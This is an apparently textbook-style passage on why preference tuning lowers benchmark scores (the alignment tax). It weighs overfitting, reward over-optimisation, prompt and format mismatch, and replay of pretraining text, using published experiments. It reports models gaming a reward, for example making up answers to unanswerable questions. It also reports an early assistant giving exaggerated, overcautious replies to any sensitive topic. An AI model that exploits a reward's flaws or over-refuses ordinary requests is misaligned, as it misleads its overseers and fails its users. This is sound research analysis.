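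The same division appears elsewhere in machine learning. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) separates "intrinsic" error, caused by having finitely many training episodes, from "external" error, caused by a change in the environment.

Real figures for the shift part can be as large as the invented ones. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), Lin, Seto and colleagues used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons judged by GPT-4. The model's accuracy was 81.7% on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons and averaged 66.4% on five other preference sets, a gap of 15.3 points.

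Part of a gap like that arises because some sets are harder to predict than others, not because of shift. After training on UltraFeedback, a smaller model, Gemma-2B, scored 74.2% on that set but 56.8% on Anthropic's human-judged conversations. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on the Anthropic conversations, it still reached only 70.8% on them. So of the 17.4 points, roughly 3.4 reflect a harder set and 14 reflect the shift. Those 14 points combine the effects of several changes, since the Anthropic set has different prompts, different models writing the answers and different judges.

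### Why the subtraction stops short of the benchmark

The alignment tax on SQuADv2 is measured in F1, which scores the answers a model writes, whereas preference accuracy scores its choice between two existing answers. Subtracting InstructGPT's F1 score from a preference accuracy of 76% is meaningless, because guessing earns 50% in preference accuracy and close to zero in F1, and nobody knows how many points of F1 a point of preference accuracy is worth. Units can differ even within one set of benchmarks. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), for example, measures the tax in accuracy on common-sense questions and in BLEU on translation.

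Subtracting one score from another works when the task and the measure stay the same. For *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) wrote new SQuAD-style questions and tested over 100 models trained on SQuAD. The models scored about as well on new Wikipedia passages as on the original test, but average F1 fell by 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. Human scores fell by at most 3 points, so harder questions explain little of the drop, and Miller and colleagues could attribute most of it to the change of text. The same comparison can't be made for preference tuning, because its training comparisons have no F1 score to use as a baseline.

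A second obstacle would remain even with a common unit. The gap above compares two sets of prompts at a single point in training, whereas the tax compares results on the same items before and after tuning. A DPO model starts out identical to its reference model, with a preference margin of zero on every pair, so in the invented example tuning has raised it from no preference to 61% accuracy on benchmark-like comparisons. This shows that the tuning transferred poorly, which is different from having done damage. There is a tax only if tuning made the model's output on the benchmark items worse, for instance because updates that fit the training comparisons also changed parameters that reading comprehension relies on.

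*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* defines its objective for choosing training data as the gain in held-out preference accuracy minus benchmark losses. This objective reflects a decision about how much each matters and doesn't explain why benchmark scores fall.

Evaluators therefore have to work indirectly, by asking what each explanation predicts. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) found no clear way to separate two sources of a score drop in a single image recognition model, so it compared how the drop varied across many models. The equivalent for preference tuning is to train several versions of a model that differ in one respect and see which score drops change.

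### Overfitting and over-optimisation

A reward model overfits when it does better on its training comparisons than on fresh ones from the same source. Over-optimisation means raising the reward model's score after real quality has stopped rising, and it can happen without overfitting. Suppose a reward model has learned that longer answers tend to be better, and this is equally true of the training comparisons and fresh ones. The reward model then passes the held-out test, but tuning pushes the answers well beyond the lengths found in either set, and they get worse as the score keeps rising.

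Held-out accuracy doesn't detect this because the held-out answers come from earlier models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, defines a "reward-model generalization gap" between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the tuned model's own answers. Measuring that gap requires people to judge those answers, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by using a large reward model in place of human judges and training smaller ones on its labels.

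The literature often doesn't distinguish overfitting from over-optimisation. Bai and colleagues trained separate reward models on two halves of their comparisons, then tuned a model against one and scored it with the other. They described the divergence between the scores as both overfitting and over-optimisation. But over-optimisation can occur without overfitting. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that with weak KL penalties most DPO-type runs peaked within the first quarter of the first pass through the data, before the model had seen any comparison twice.

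### Prompt mismatch and format mismatch

Distribution shift also covers two causes. With prompt mismatch, the tuning prompts contain few tasks like those in the benchmark. Nothing in the training rewards the model for staying good at translation, for example, and the KL penalty applies only to prompts that appear in training. With format mismatch, the model can still do the task but no longer answers in the form the test requires. For example, it finds the right age group in the DROP passage but loses points for answering in a full sentence.

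If the training prompts cause the drop in scores, the developer has to change the training data, whereas a format problem may need only a different instruction or a more lenient grading rule. Adding thousands of reading-comprehension prompts removes the prompt mismatch, but if the judges prefer answers in complete sentences, it also makes the format mismatch worse, so F1 could fall further.

*Preference Data Selection* makes an argument that conflicts with the prompt-mismatch explanation. It reasons that preference data should interfere more with general tasks when the two share similar vocabulary, because both would then update the same parameters. Unfamiliar prompts would therefore lower scores less. The paper's own results give this little support. The benchmark average fell by 0.95 points after training on the least similar data, and by 1.43, 0.73 and 0.84 points after training on three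 groups of more similar data.

### Lost and hidden ability

A lower score after preference tuning may mean that the model has lost an ability or that the ability is hidden. A lost ability needs substantial retraining to return, while a hidden one returns with a different prompt, a few examples or very little training. Format mismatch always leaves the ability hidden, but the other three causes could in principle hide it or erase it. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) classes the alignment tax as a constraint on behaviour and uses "catastrophic forgetting" only for erasure, but we cannot tell which has occurred from the difference between two scores alone.

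Retraining can show whether an ability was only hidden, provided that it doesn't teach the ability again. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, ruled out reteaching by using invented facts. They taught a model to answer questions about 100,000 made-up people and then trained it on 20,000 new ones. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. They then retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Even at the end of training on the new people, this recovered 96% of the knowledge. The retraining questions did not contain the tested answers, and the model could not have guessed facts such as birthdays, so it must have kept them.

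The control is weaker for skills such as reading comprehension, because practice on half of the questions can improve performance on the other half. For these skills, the evaluator should also check how much training a model that never had the skill needs to reach the same score.

A single drop can also combine both kinds of damage. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) also trained models on invented biographies. At first, learning new facts shifted the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, which made some of them inaccessible. As training on the new facts continued, much of that shift reversed and recall partly returned, while separate changes gradually degraded individual facts. A researcher who measures accuracy at only one point in training cannot tell the two processes apart. Both experiments show what can happen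 to a model's knowledge, but neither used preference tuning, so they don't show what RLHF or DPO usually does.

### The predictions side by side

The table gives what each cause predicts if it acts alone. "Longer training" means more steps on the same data.

| Observation | Overfitting | Over-optimisation | Prompt mismatch | Format mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between training and held-out preferences | Large, and grows with the tax | Can be small | Can be small | Can be small |
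| Longer training | Tax grows as comparisons repeat | Tax grows once real quality has peaked, even in the first pass | Tax grows as the model moves away from the reference model | Tax levels off once the answer style has settled |
| Adding benchmark-like prompts | Helps no more than other fresh prompts | Helps only if the reward model judges them well | Helps more than the same number of other prompts | Helps only if the preferred answers fit the test's format |
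| Adding pretraining text | May help by restraining memorisation | May help by slowing the drift | Helps if the text contains the missing tasks | May help by preserving other ways of answering |
| Few-shot examples | Little help | Little help, unless the fault is one of style | Help if the ability is hidden | Recover most of the loss |
| Brief retraining on the task | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Works if the ability is hidden | Works quickly |
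| Tasks that suffer most | No special pattern; fresh tuning-type prompts suffer too | Those where the reward model's errors cost points | Those rarest in the tuning prompts | Those with strict grading of generated text |

Some of these predictions are firmer than others. Overfitting by definition produces a gap between training and held-out preferences, so a tax without that gap must have another cause. The few-shot prediction for format mismatch is less certain, because a heavily tuned model may keep to its usual style whatever examples it is given. In that case, a grader that accepts any correct wording is the better test. The row on longer training holds only if the damage is steady, and the partial recovery Palit and colleagues observed is a reason not to rely on it.

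### Why many observations fit either explanation

The explanations are compatible, and a small, narrow set of prompts can cause both problems. If a developer makes ten passes over 2,000 customer requests, none of which involves translation, the model can memorise the comparisons, and nothing in the data maintains its ability to translate. Another 50,000 customer requests would fix the overfitting but not the mismatch. Adding 200 translation prompts, each repeated ten times, would reduce the mismatch, but the model could still memorise them. A fix for one problem that recovers half of the loss therefore doesn't rule out the other explanation.

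Several common findings don't help distinguish between the explanations, including the most familiar one, that the tax grows as tuning goes on. A stronger KL penalty should shrink the tax under any of the four causes, since it keeps the model closer to where it started. The benefit of mixing in pretraining text, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, is nearly as ambiguous, because the text supplies tasks that the prompts leave out but also limits how far the model can change to fit the training comparisons.

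A rising preference margin also fits both explanations. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports that across 13 DPO settings of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, higher margins went with lower scores on logic probes (a correlation of −0.91). Over-optimisation predicts this. Prompt mismatch does too, because a model with a higher margin has usually moved further from its reference model, and prompt mismatch predicts a larger loss the further the model moves.

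High accuracy on held-out preferences is evidence against overfitting, but not against the other three causes. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a high average can also hide systematic errors on a subgroup of prompts.

Changing the reward is somewhat more informative. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024), removing any component of a hand-designed reward increased the alignment tax on SuperNI, a collection of language tasks. Since the loss varied with the reward, prompts alone cannot explain it. But a different reward also changes the length and style of the answers, so the result is as consistent with format mismatch as with over-optimisation.

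## Training prompts that leave the benchmark tasks out

OpenAI tuned InstructGPT on prompts that customers had typed into the Playground, its web interface for trying out models. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors label the prompts in the reward-model data by task. Open-ended generation, such as writing a story, made up 45.6% of the prompts, and brainstorming 11.2%. Closed question answering, where the answer has to come from a supplied text, made up 2.6%, and extracting information from a text 1.9%. More than 96% of the training data was in English. The benchmark losses were largest in reading comprehension and translation from French, which the tuning prompts rarely asked for.

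Training on benchmark-like tasks also transferred poorly to what customers wanted. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions, using about a million examples from each. On customers' prompts, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

### How behaviour drifts on prompts that training never uses

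Each round of PPO used 512 customer prompts. If these had the same mix as the reward-model data, about 13 were closed question answering and 10 were extraction. The reward and the KL penalty depended only on the model's answers to these prompts, but each update changed parameters that all tasks share.

Suppose an update makes the model worse at brainstorming. The next batch contains dozens of brainstorming prompts, so the reward falls or the penalty rises, and later updates can reverse the damage. If the same update makes the model worse at translating French, neither changes, because no prompt in the batch asks for a translation. InstructGPT went through about 4,000 updates, and such side effects could build up over all of them.

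A capable reward model doesn't prevent these losses. OpenAI's reward model began as a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned on nine public datasets, including DROP and QuAC, yet the PPO models lost points on both. Whatever the reward model had learned about those tasks could affect tuning only through the answers it scored, which were answers to customers' prompts.

Drift can also be useful. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could follow instructions in French and answer questions about code more reliably than GPT-3, although both were rare in the tuning data. But it often replied in English to prompts in other languages. Asked in Swedish for a short story about a frog, it wrote one in English, with the Swedish word for frog left in. Both following instructions and writing in English had generalized to rarely seen prompts. Prompt mismatch therefore explains why training failed to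 correct a loss, but not why the score fell rather than rose.

### The overlap of two gradients

Calculus gives part of the answer. Let $J(\theta)$ be the tuning objective and $S(\theta)$ a smooth stand-in for the benchmark score, such as the average log-probability of the reference answers. The gradient $\nabla J$ lists how much $J$ would rise for a small increase in each parameter, and $\nabla S$ does the same for the benchmark. After one training step of size $\eta$ along $\nabla J$,

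$$S(\theta+\eta\nabla J)-S(\theta)\;\approx\;\eta\,\nabla S\cdot\nabla J$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, tuning also raises the benchmark score, and if it is negative, tuning lowers the score, which is the alignment tax.

Suppose a model has two parameters, with $\nabla J=(3,4)$ and $\nabla S=(2,-2)$. The overlap is $6-8=-2$, so a step of size 0.01 lowers the score by 0.02. If the developer adds benchmark-like prompts with weight $w$ and a reward that tracks the score, the training gradient gains $w\nabla S$ and the overlap gains $w\,\|\nabla S\|^2$. Since $\|\nabla S\|^2=8$, a weight of 0.25 is enough to cancel the loss. The added term is never negative, whatever the other prompts are. A developer who leaves a task out of the prompts loses this term, and whether the score rises or falls then depends on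 how the remaining tasks overlap with the missing one.

The formula uses gradients, but F1 and exact match change in jumps, so they have no useful gradient. To get around this, *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a difference in evaluation scores, then replaces the score with a differentiable loss and derives from that loss a first-order constraint on each update. Adam, the optimiser OpenAI used, also rescales the gradient separately for each parameter, so the relevant overlap is with the rescaled update. The approximation holds only for one small step, after which both gradients have changed.

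It also fails near a peak, where no small change to the model would improve its performance on the task. There $\nabla S$ is close to zero, so the first-order effect vanishes and leaves a second-order loss, which quadruples when the distance moved doubles. *The Geometry of Forgetting* derives this loss for the reverse problem, in which later training erodes a model's alignment. It gives the damage from a parameter change $\delta$ as $\tfrac12\delta^\top F_A\delta$, where the Fisher information matrix $F_A$ records how sensitive the aligned behaviour is to each direction of change. A pretrained model should be near such a peak for predicting pretraining text, but it is clearly not at one for every benchmark, since several of InstructGPT's scores went up.

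### Young's geometric theory of the tax

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, builds a theory on a related kind of overlap. It concerns the model's internal representations, the vectors of numbers it computes while processing text, where the formula above concerns gradients of parameters. Young assumes that moving the representation along a certain direction $v$, of length one, makes the model safer. Other directions, which together span a "capability subspace", affect how well it does particular tasks. The tax rate is the squared length of the part of $v$ that lies inside that subspace:

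$$\tau=\|P_C\,v\|^2=\cos^2\alpha$$

Here $P_C$ projects onto the capability subspace, and $\alpha$ is the angle between $v$ and that subspace. The rate is 0 at 90 degrees, so safety can improve with no loss of capability. It is 0.25 at 60 degrees and 1 at 0 degrees.

Suppose training can move the representation by at most a distance $B$. Moving it the full distance along $v$ gains $B$ units of safety. If capability must stay the same, training can use only directions outside the subspace, and the largest possible gain is $B\sin\alpha$. This is 87% of the full gain when $\alpha$ is 60 degrees and 34% when it is 20 degrees.

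Young also splits the rate into two parts to predict how it changes as models grow. One part arises because a model with limited room stores unrelated features in overlapping directions, and it shrinks in inverse proportion to the dimension of the representation. The other part comes from the tasks themselves and remains at any model size. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may use the same skills as manipulation, such as modelling what the reader believes. Reading comprehension has no such obvious connection to anything a preference judge would penalize, so on this theory a larger model should lose less of it.

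The theory rests on strong assumptions, most of which Young states. Safety and capability must correspond to straight directions in representation space. The distance limit is a local approximation to the KL penalty, so it may fail when tuning moves the model far. The rate of shrinkage depends on how features pack together, which may differ in real models. Squaring the projection also removes its sign, so $\tau$ is the same whether a step towards safety moves the model towards greater capability or away from it, even though the first should count as a bonus.

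The assumption hardest to reconcile with prompt mismatch is that one average shift in representation can stand for the shifts on all inputs. A parameter update moves the representation differently on different prompts. In the prompt-mismatch explanation, the KL penalty restrains the shift on customer requests, while the benchmark measures the effect of the shift on French sentences. A theory with a single shift cannot distinguish between these two shifts.

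Young reports no experiments but describes how to test the theory. A researcher would locate the safety and capability directions in a model before tuning it, compute the angles between them, predict which scores will fall and by how much, and then tune the model and check. Repeating this with models of different sizes would show whether each task's tax rate approaches zero or levels off as models grow. OpenAI's results can't replace that test. With plain PPO, the zero-shot tax on SQuADv2 grew with model size, which appears to count against the theory, but with pretraining text mixed in, the largest model had the smallest tax. The total tax also depends on how far tuning moved each model, which OpenAI didn't publish.

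### Mixing pretraining text back in

OpenAI's own remedy was to give the model something to do besides customer requests. Ouyang and colleagues called the method PPO-ptx and used it for the models they released as InstructGPT. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim T}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

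The first part is the PPO reward from before, averaged over customer prompts $P$. The second is the pretraining objective, the log-probability of passages $z$ drawn at random from GPT-3's training text $T$. The coefficient $\gamma$ is 0 in plain PPO and 27.8 in PPO-ptx. In PPO-ptx, the model trains on eight passages for every customer prompt it answers, or about two million passages in all.

The coefficient sets the weight of the pretraining gradient, and the data ratio sets how accurately each batch estimates that gradient's direction. With four passages per prompt, the model's loss on pretraining text often rose throughout the run despite the replay. A ratio of 32 gave better human ratings in preliminary tests but took several times as long. Ouyang and colleagues compromised on a ratio of eight, which doubled the training time compared with no replay.

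They chose the coefficient by testing a range of values on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. At 20 or above, the drops in DROP and SQuADv2 scores disappeared. The reward on held-out prompts fell as the coefficient rose, but human ratings hardly changed.

The table shows how replay affected the largest models' scores. The last column gives the share of the drop from GPT-3 to PPO that PPO-ptx recovered. A value above 100% means PPO-ptx scored higher than GPT-3.

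| Benchmark and prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 | 78% |
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 | 101% |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 | 15% |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 | 74% |
| QuAC, zero-shot | 42.55 | 34.52 | 41.60 | 88% |
| QuAC, few-shot | 45.38 | 36.00 | 46.99 | 117% |
| French to English, zero-shot | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 | 69% |
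| French to English, few-shot | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 | 76% |
| HellaSwag, zero-shot | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 168% |
| HellaSwag, few-shot | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 191% |

Replay's best-known repair is on few-shot SQuADv2, where it recovered the whole 18-point loss. Its worst result is on zero-shot DROP, where it recovered almost nothing. This difference in recovery is sharper in the smaller models. At 1.3 billion parameters, replay raised the few-shot SQuADv2 score from 48.1 to 58.3, close to GPT-3's 58.9. The zero-shot score was 45.5 with replay and 45.4 without it, compared with 52.0 for GPT-3. Replay didn't improve the zero-shot score at 6 billion parameters either. The coefficient sweep used the 1.3-billion-parameter model, so the complete recovery reported there probably refers to few-shot prompts.

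Replay has a mixed record since. Experiments in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* found it much less effective on other models.

### A KL penalty a hundred times as strong

Replay takes a lot of compute, and a stronger KL penalty would be a simpler way to keep the model near its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model by switching replay off, making GPT-3 the reference model and raising $\beta$ in stages from its usual range to 2.0, a hundred times the default of 0.02. For an answer with a log ratio of 10, the penalty reduced the reward by 0.2 points at the default and by 20 points at the highest setting. The reward on held-out prompts dropped sharply, and the scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still didn't fully recover. They concluded that the "pretraining data distribution is critical" for repairing the losses.

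The loss survives a penalty strong enough to make the model give up much of its reward, which is better evidence for prompt mismatch than the success of replay is. If the model had caused the loss by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, that penalty should have removed most of the tax. It should also have removed most of a loss caused by overfitting, since a model that has to stay close to GPT-3 on the training prompts can't memorise much about them. The loss is more likely to arise on other prompts, where the penalty doesn't apply.

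The experiment has a weakness because OpenAI published no benchmark scores for PPO's starting model. If supervised fine-tuning had already damaged reading comprehension, a penalty on customer prompts probably wouldn't repair it, whereas training on fresh pretraining text might. The remaining drop in scores would then come from supervised fine-tuning rather than preference tuning. The sweep also covered only one model size and two benchmarks.

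### Missing tasks or general restraint

The comparison doesn't fully support OpenAI's conclusion, because replay and the KL penalty differ in more than the text they use. Replay trains the model to predict text that people wrote, while the penalty only compares the probabilities that the model and the reference model give to the model's own answers. Replay also used eight times as many examples. OpenAI reported no run that changed the text but kept the method fixed, such as computing the same KL penalty on pretraining passages, so it didn't show that the text itself matters.

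Replay is also a regulariser, which limits how far the model can change in general. If GPT-3 starts near the best parameters for predicting its pretraining text, the replay gradient is small at first and grows as PPO moves the model away from them. Replay also made OpenAI's training more stable. Every 1.3- and 6-billion-parameter run without it diverged at learning rates above about $8\times10^{-6}$, and adding it made the results less sensitive to the learning rate. Because replay restrains memorising as well as forgetting, the recovery on SQuADv2 is compatible with overfitting as the original cause.

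If replay acts as a general restraint, it should pull the model back towards GPT-3 everywhere, and the published scores can be used to check this. CrowS-Pairs, a test of social bias, consists of paired sentences that differ in a detail such as whether a hard-working man is called Carl or Jerome. Ouyang and colleagues measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the two sentences, from 0 (all on one) to 1 (equal). When the sentences stood alone, the largest GPT-3 scored 0.410, PPO 0.326 and PPO-ptx 0.413, so replay restored GPT-3's score almost exactly. When an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased came first, the scores were 0.362, 0.270 and 0.243, so replay did not bring the model any closer to GPT-3.

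So replay returned the model to its old behaviour on plain text and left its behaviour on instructions roughly as PPO had made it. The reading-comprehension scores fit this pattern. A few-shot prompt gives the model a run of similar items to continue, which looks more like web text, whereas a zero-shot prompt relies on an instruction, as customers' requests do. Human ratings also fit, since replay made little difference to labelers' preferences when they judged answers to prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. If replay had worked by reducing overfitting, those answers should have improved too.

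The results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, don't fully fit this pattern. OpenAI put six worked examples in front of each question. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models, PPO raised the share of true answers from 31% to 55%, and replay brought it back to 30%. In the largest models, PPO raised it from 28% to 75%, and replay lowered it only to 71%. On plain text and few-shot prompts, the small models seem to have returned to GPT-3's behavior, including its faults, but the largest models kept most of what they had learned from PPO.

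On balance, the pattern suggests that replay protects behaviour on the kinds of text it contains, but that text may not have supplied the missing benchmark tasks. OpenAI drew the passages at random, and nobody has reported how many of them resembled a SQuADv2 item or a translation. A training run with such passages filtered out would test this. If the scores still recovered, ordinary text would be enough to keep the relevant parameters from changing much.

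### RL's Razor and the KL penalty

A more recent result seems to contradict the KL experiment. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that the KL divergence between the original and tuned models, measured only on prompts from the new task, predicts how much the model forgets. If that is right, a penalty that keeps KL low on customer prompts should have protected the SQuADv2 score.

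Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no preference data or KL penalty. The researchers varied the training settings over dozens of runs and measured forgetting on six benchmarks outside the training task, including HellaSwag and MMLU. Supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the new task but reduced it on the old ones, while reinforcement learning achieved similar gains with little loss. A quadratic function of KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

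The higher figure of 0.96, which Lambert quotes in the textbook, comes from a toy experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones and tracked its accuracy on the clothing. Over about 500 runs and checkpoints for each training method, KL on the digits predicted forgetting far better than the size of the change in the parameters (0.34 to 0.58, depending on the measure) or in the internal activations (0.52 to 0.55).

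In the toy setting, they worked out which correct labels for each image would move the network least, in KL, and fine-tuned on those. The network forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning, so the relationship between KL and forgetting in this setting is more than a correlation. They also computed the gradient overlap at each step. Updates that produced more KL on the digits tended to point more towards higher loss on the clothing, which links the KL result to the first-order formula above.

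The two findings conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI reported that the penalty never fully restored the scores, which leaves room for the partial recovery that Shenfeld and colleagues would expect. *RL's Razor* also measured forgetting relative to the model that entered training, whereas OpenAI compared its models with GPT-3, so OpenAI's measured loss included any damage from supervised fine-tuning. The direction of the KL differs too. OpenAI's penalty averages over the tuned model's answers, while the best predictor in *RL's Razor* averages over the original model's answers and so increases more when the tuned model stops giving an answer it used to give. This difference probably matters little, since OpenAI's direction still reached an $R^2$ of 0.93 in the toy experiment.

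Replay conflicts with the strongest claim in *RL's Razor*, that KL on the new task determines forgetting whatever the training method. It adds training on text outside the new task, which none of the runs by Shenfeld and colleagues did. The few-shot SQuADv2 scores of plain PPO and PPO-ptx differ by 18 points. If the two models moved equally far from the reference model on customer prompts, a developer couldn't have used KL on those prompts to tell which one had kept its reading ability. OpenAI didn't publish the KL for either model, so that premise is untested. But KL on the new task can reflect forgetting elsewhere only as long as changes on the new task come with changes on other text, and replay is designed to limit the changes on other text while the model learns the new task.

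Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, repeated the comparison on Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters and found that the link between KL and forgetting did not always hold. They agree that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, and attribute this to the model training on answers it has just generated. To test whether the KL penalty also contributes, they switched it off, which made little difference except in Llama models trained on IFEval.

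Chen and colleagues also show that a mismatch between training prompts and benchmark tasks need not lower scores by itself. They trained Llama 3.1 8B only on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and tested it on instruction following, exam questions, competition mathematics and safety, all very different from the training task. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a larger model lowered the average on these other tasks by 36.4 points. Reinforcement learning on Countdown raised it by 0.5 points, even though it improved the Countdown score more than supervised fine-tuning did (by 60.4 points against 25.5).

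InstructGPT also learned from its own answers, but its scores still fell. Its reward came from a fallible model of human preferences, while Chen and colleagues used automatic checks of the answers. It also started from a lightly fine-tuned GPT-3, while they started from a finished assistant. Nobody has tested the effect of each difference separately.

DPO should be more prone to forgetting, because it usually trains on a fixed set of answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested one method of this type, SimPO, which is similar to DPO but uses no reference model. On the chemistry questions, it caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. Yet DPO raised most of Olmo 3's benchmark scores. This is consistent with the prompt-mismatch explanation, because Olmo 3's preference prompts covered many of the tested skills. But the prompts also covered following exact instructions, and the Think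 models' scores on that skill fell.

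## Overfitting and over-optimisation of the preference signal

Gaps in prompt coverage can't explain every loss. More than a tenth of the tuning prompts for Olmo 3's Think models required following exact instructions, yet the models got worse at it. When a score falls on a skill that the prompts cover, the model may have trained on the preference signal for too long, or optimised for it more than the signal's accuracy justifies.

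SQuADv2 can illustrate how over-optimisation might lower benchmark scores. Some of its questions have no answer in the passage, and OpenAI's prompt asks for the reply "Not in background" in those cases. Suppose labelers tend to prefer a definite answer to a reply that there isn't one, because on customers' prompts the definite answer is usually right. The reward model then learns to score definite answers slightly higher. This hardly matters early in tuning, when the model has easier ways to raise its reward. Once those run out, the model starts to make up answers to unanswerable questions, which raises its reward but lowers its SQuADv2 score.

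Bai and colleagues found a real case of this in early versions of Anthropic's assistant, which gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as urging users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. They attributed this to over-optimising for harmlessness. The crowdworkers who collected the harmlessness data had tried to provoke harmful replies and had picked the more harmful of each pair, so the comparisons showed what to avoid but little about what an excellent reply would be. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. Changing the prompts can therefore repair a fault in the reward, which is one more reason why a successful repair doesn't identify the cause.

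### Anthropic's split test

To measure over-optimisation, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They tuned language models with PPO against the first reward model and scored the models' answers with both throughout training. They did this for seven sizes of language model, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, once with 52-billion-parameter reward models and once with reward models the same size as the language model. Only differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful, so they subtracted each reward model's average score on a held-out set before comparing the two.

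The two reward models gave the answers similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model scored them higher than the second did. Larger reward models were more robust.

Each reward model was trained on its comparisons only once, so this divergence doesn't require repeated passes. It arises because each half of the data leaves its reward model with some errors of its own, and tuning exploits the errors of the reward model it uses. The test can't detect errors that both reward models share, such as overrating long answers, because these raise both scores together. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which means the test may understate the problem.

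A gap between the scores is also weaker evidence than a decline. Bai and colleagues report only that the second score was lower than the first, so both may still have been rising. Their large RLHF models improved on zero-shot benchmarks.

Bai and colleagues compared the reward model's predictions with crowdworkers' preferences for the final version of their assistant. Crowdworkers chose between replies from snapshots of the assistant from different points in training, and the researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players. The reward model predicted much more improvement than the crowdworkers' choices showed. To find out why, they computed four ratings for each snapshot.

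| Rating | Conversations | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Naive prediction | Held-out prompts | Reward model's average score |
| Score on live data | Crowdworkers' own conversations | Reward model's average score |
| Ranking on live data | Crowdworkers' own conversations | Reward model's choice between replies |
| Crowdworker preference | Crowdworkers' own conversations | People's choice between replies |

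The first and second ratings differ only in the conversations used. On a held-out prompt, the snapshot adds one reply to a conversation that other models wrote, whereas in the live tests the competing snapshots write every reply. This difference explained a significant part of the gap. The second and third ratings differ only in how scores are turned into ratings, which had little effect. The remaining gap, between the third and fourth ratings, comes from the reward model and people disagreeing about the same replies, as over-optimisation would produce.

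The analysis therefore breaks down an error in predicting how much people will like a chatbot. It doesn't break down the gap between the two reward models in the split test, which used different training runs, and it uses no benchmark. It is relevant to the alignment tax as a warning, because much of the reward model's apparent failure came from comparing two kinds of conversation.

### The over-optimisation curve

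Gao and colleagues located the point where quality starts to fall. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" judge in place of people. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels, tuned a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold score as the language model moved away from its starting point.

They measured the distance as $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$. The square root is natural because a small change to a model shifts its expected reward in proportion to the size of the change, but shifts the KL divergence in proportion to the square. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

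$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each set-up. (Gao and colleagues write $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but $\beta$ already stands for the strength of the KL penalty.) Setting the derivative $a-b-b\log d$ to zero puts the peak at $d^*=e^{a/b-1}$, where the gold score is $b\,d^*$. With the invented values $a=1$ and $b=0.3$, quality peaks at a distance of 10.3, with a gold score of 3.1. By a distance of 28 the whole gain has gone, and further tuning makes the model worse than it was at the start. The formula can't be right very close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

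For a language model of 1.2 billion parameters, $a$ could stay the same across reward model sizes, and only $b$ had to change. Larger reward models gave better gold scores, which with a fixed $a$ means a smaller $b$ and a later, higher peak. More comparisons also helped, but Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

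Training the reward model on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but making four passes over the original comparisons did not change it. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues trained on human comparisons and found that several passes quickly overfit the reward model and visibly worsened its loss on held-out data, so they stopped after one. The results may differ because human labels are inconsistent, unlike those from a gold reward model, and extra passes give the reward model the chance to memorise the inconsistencies.

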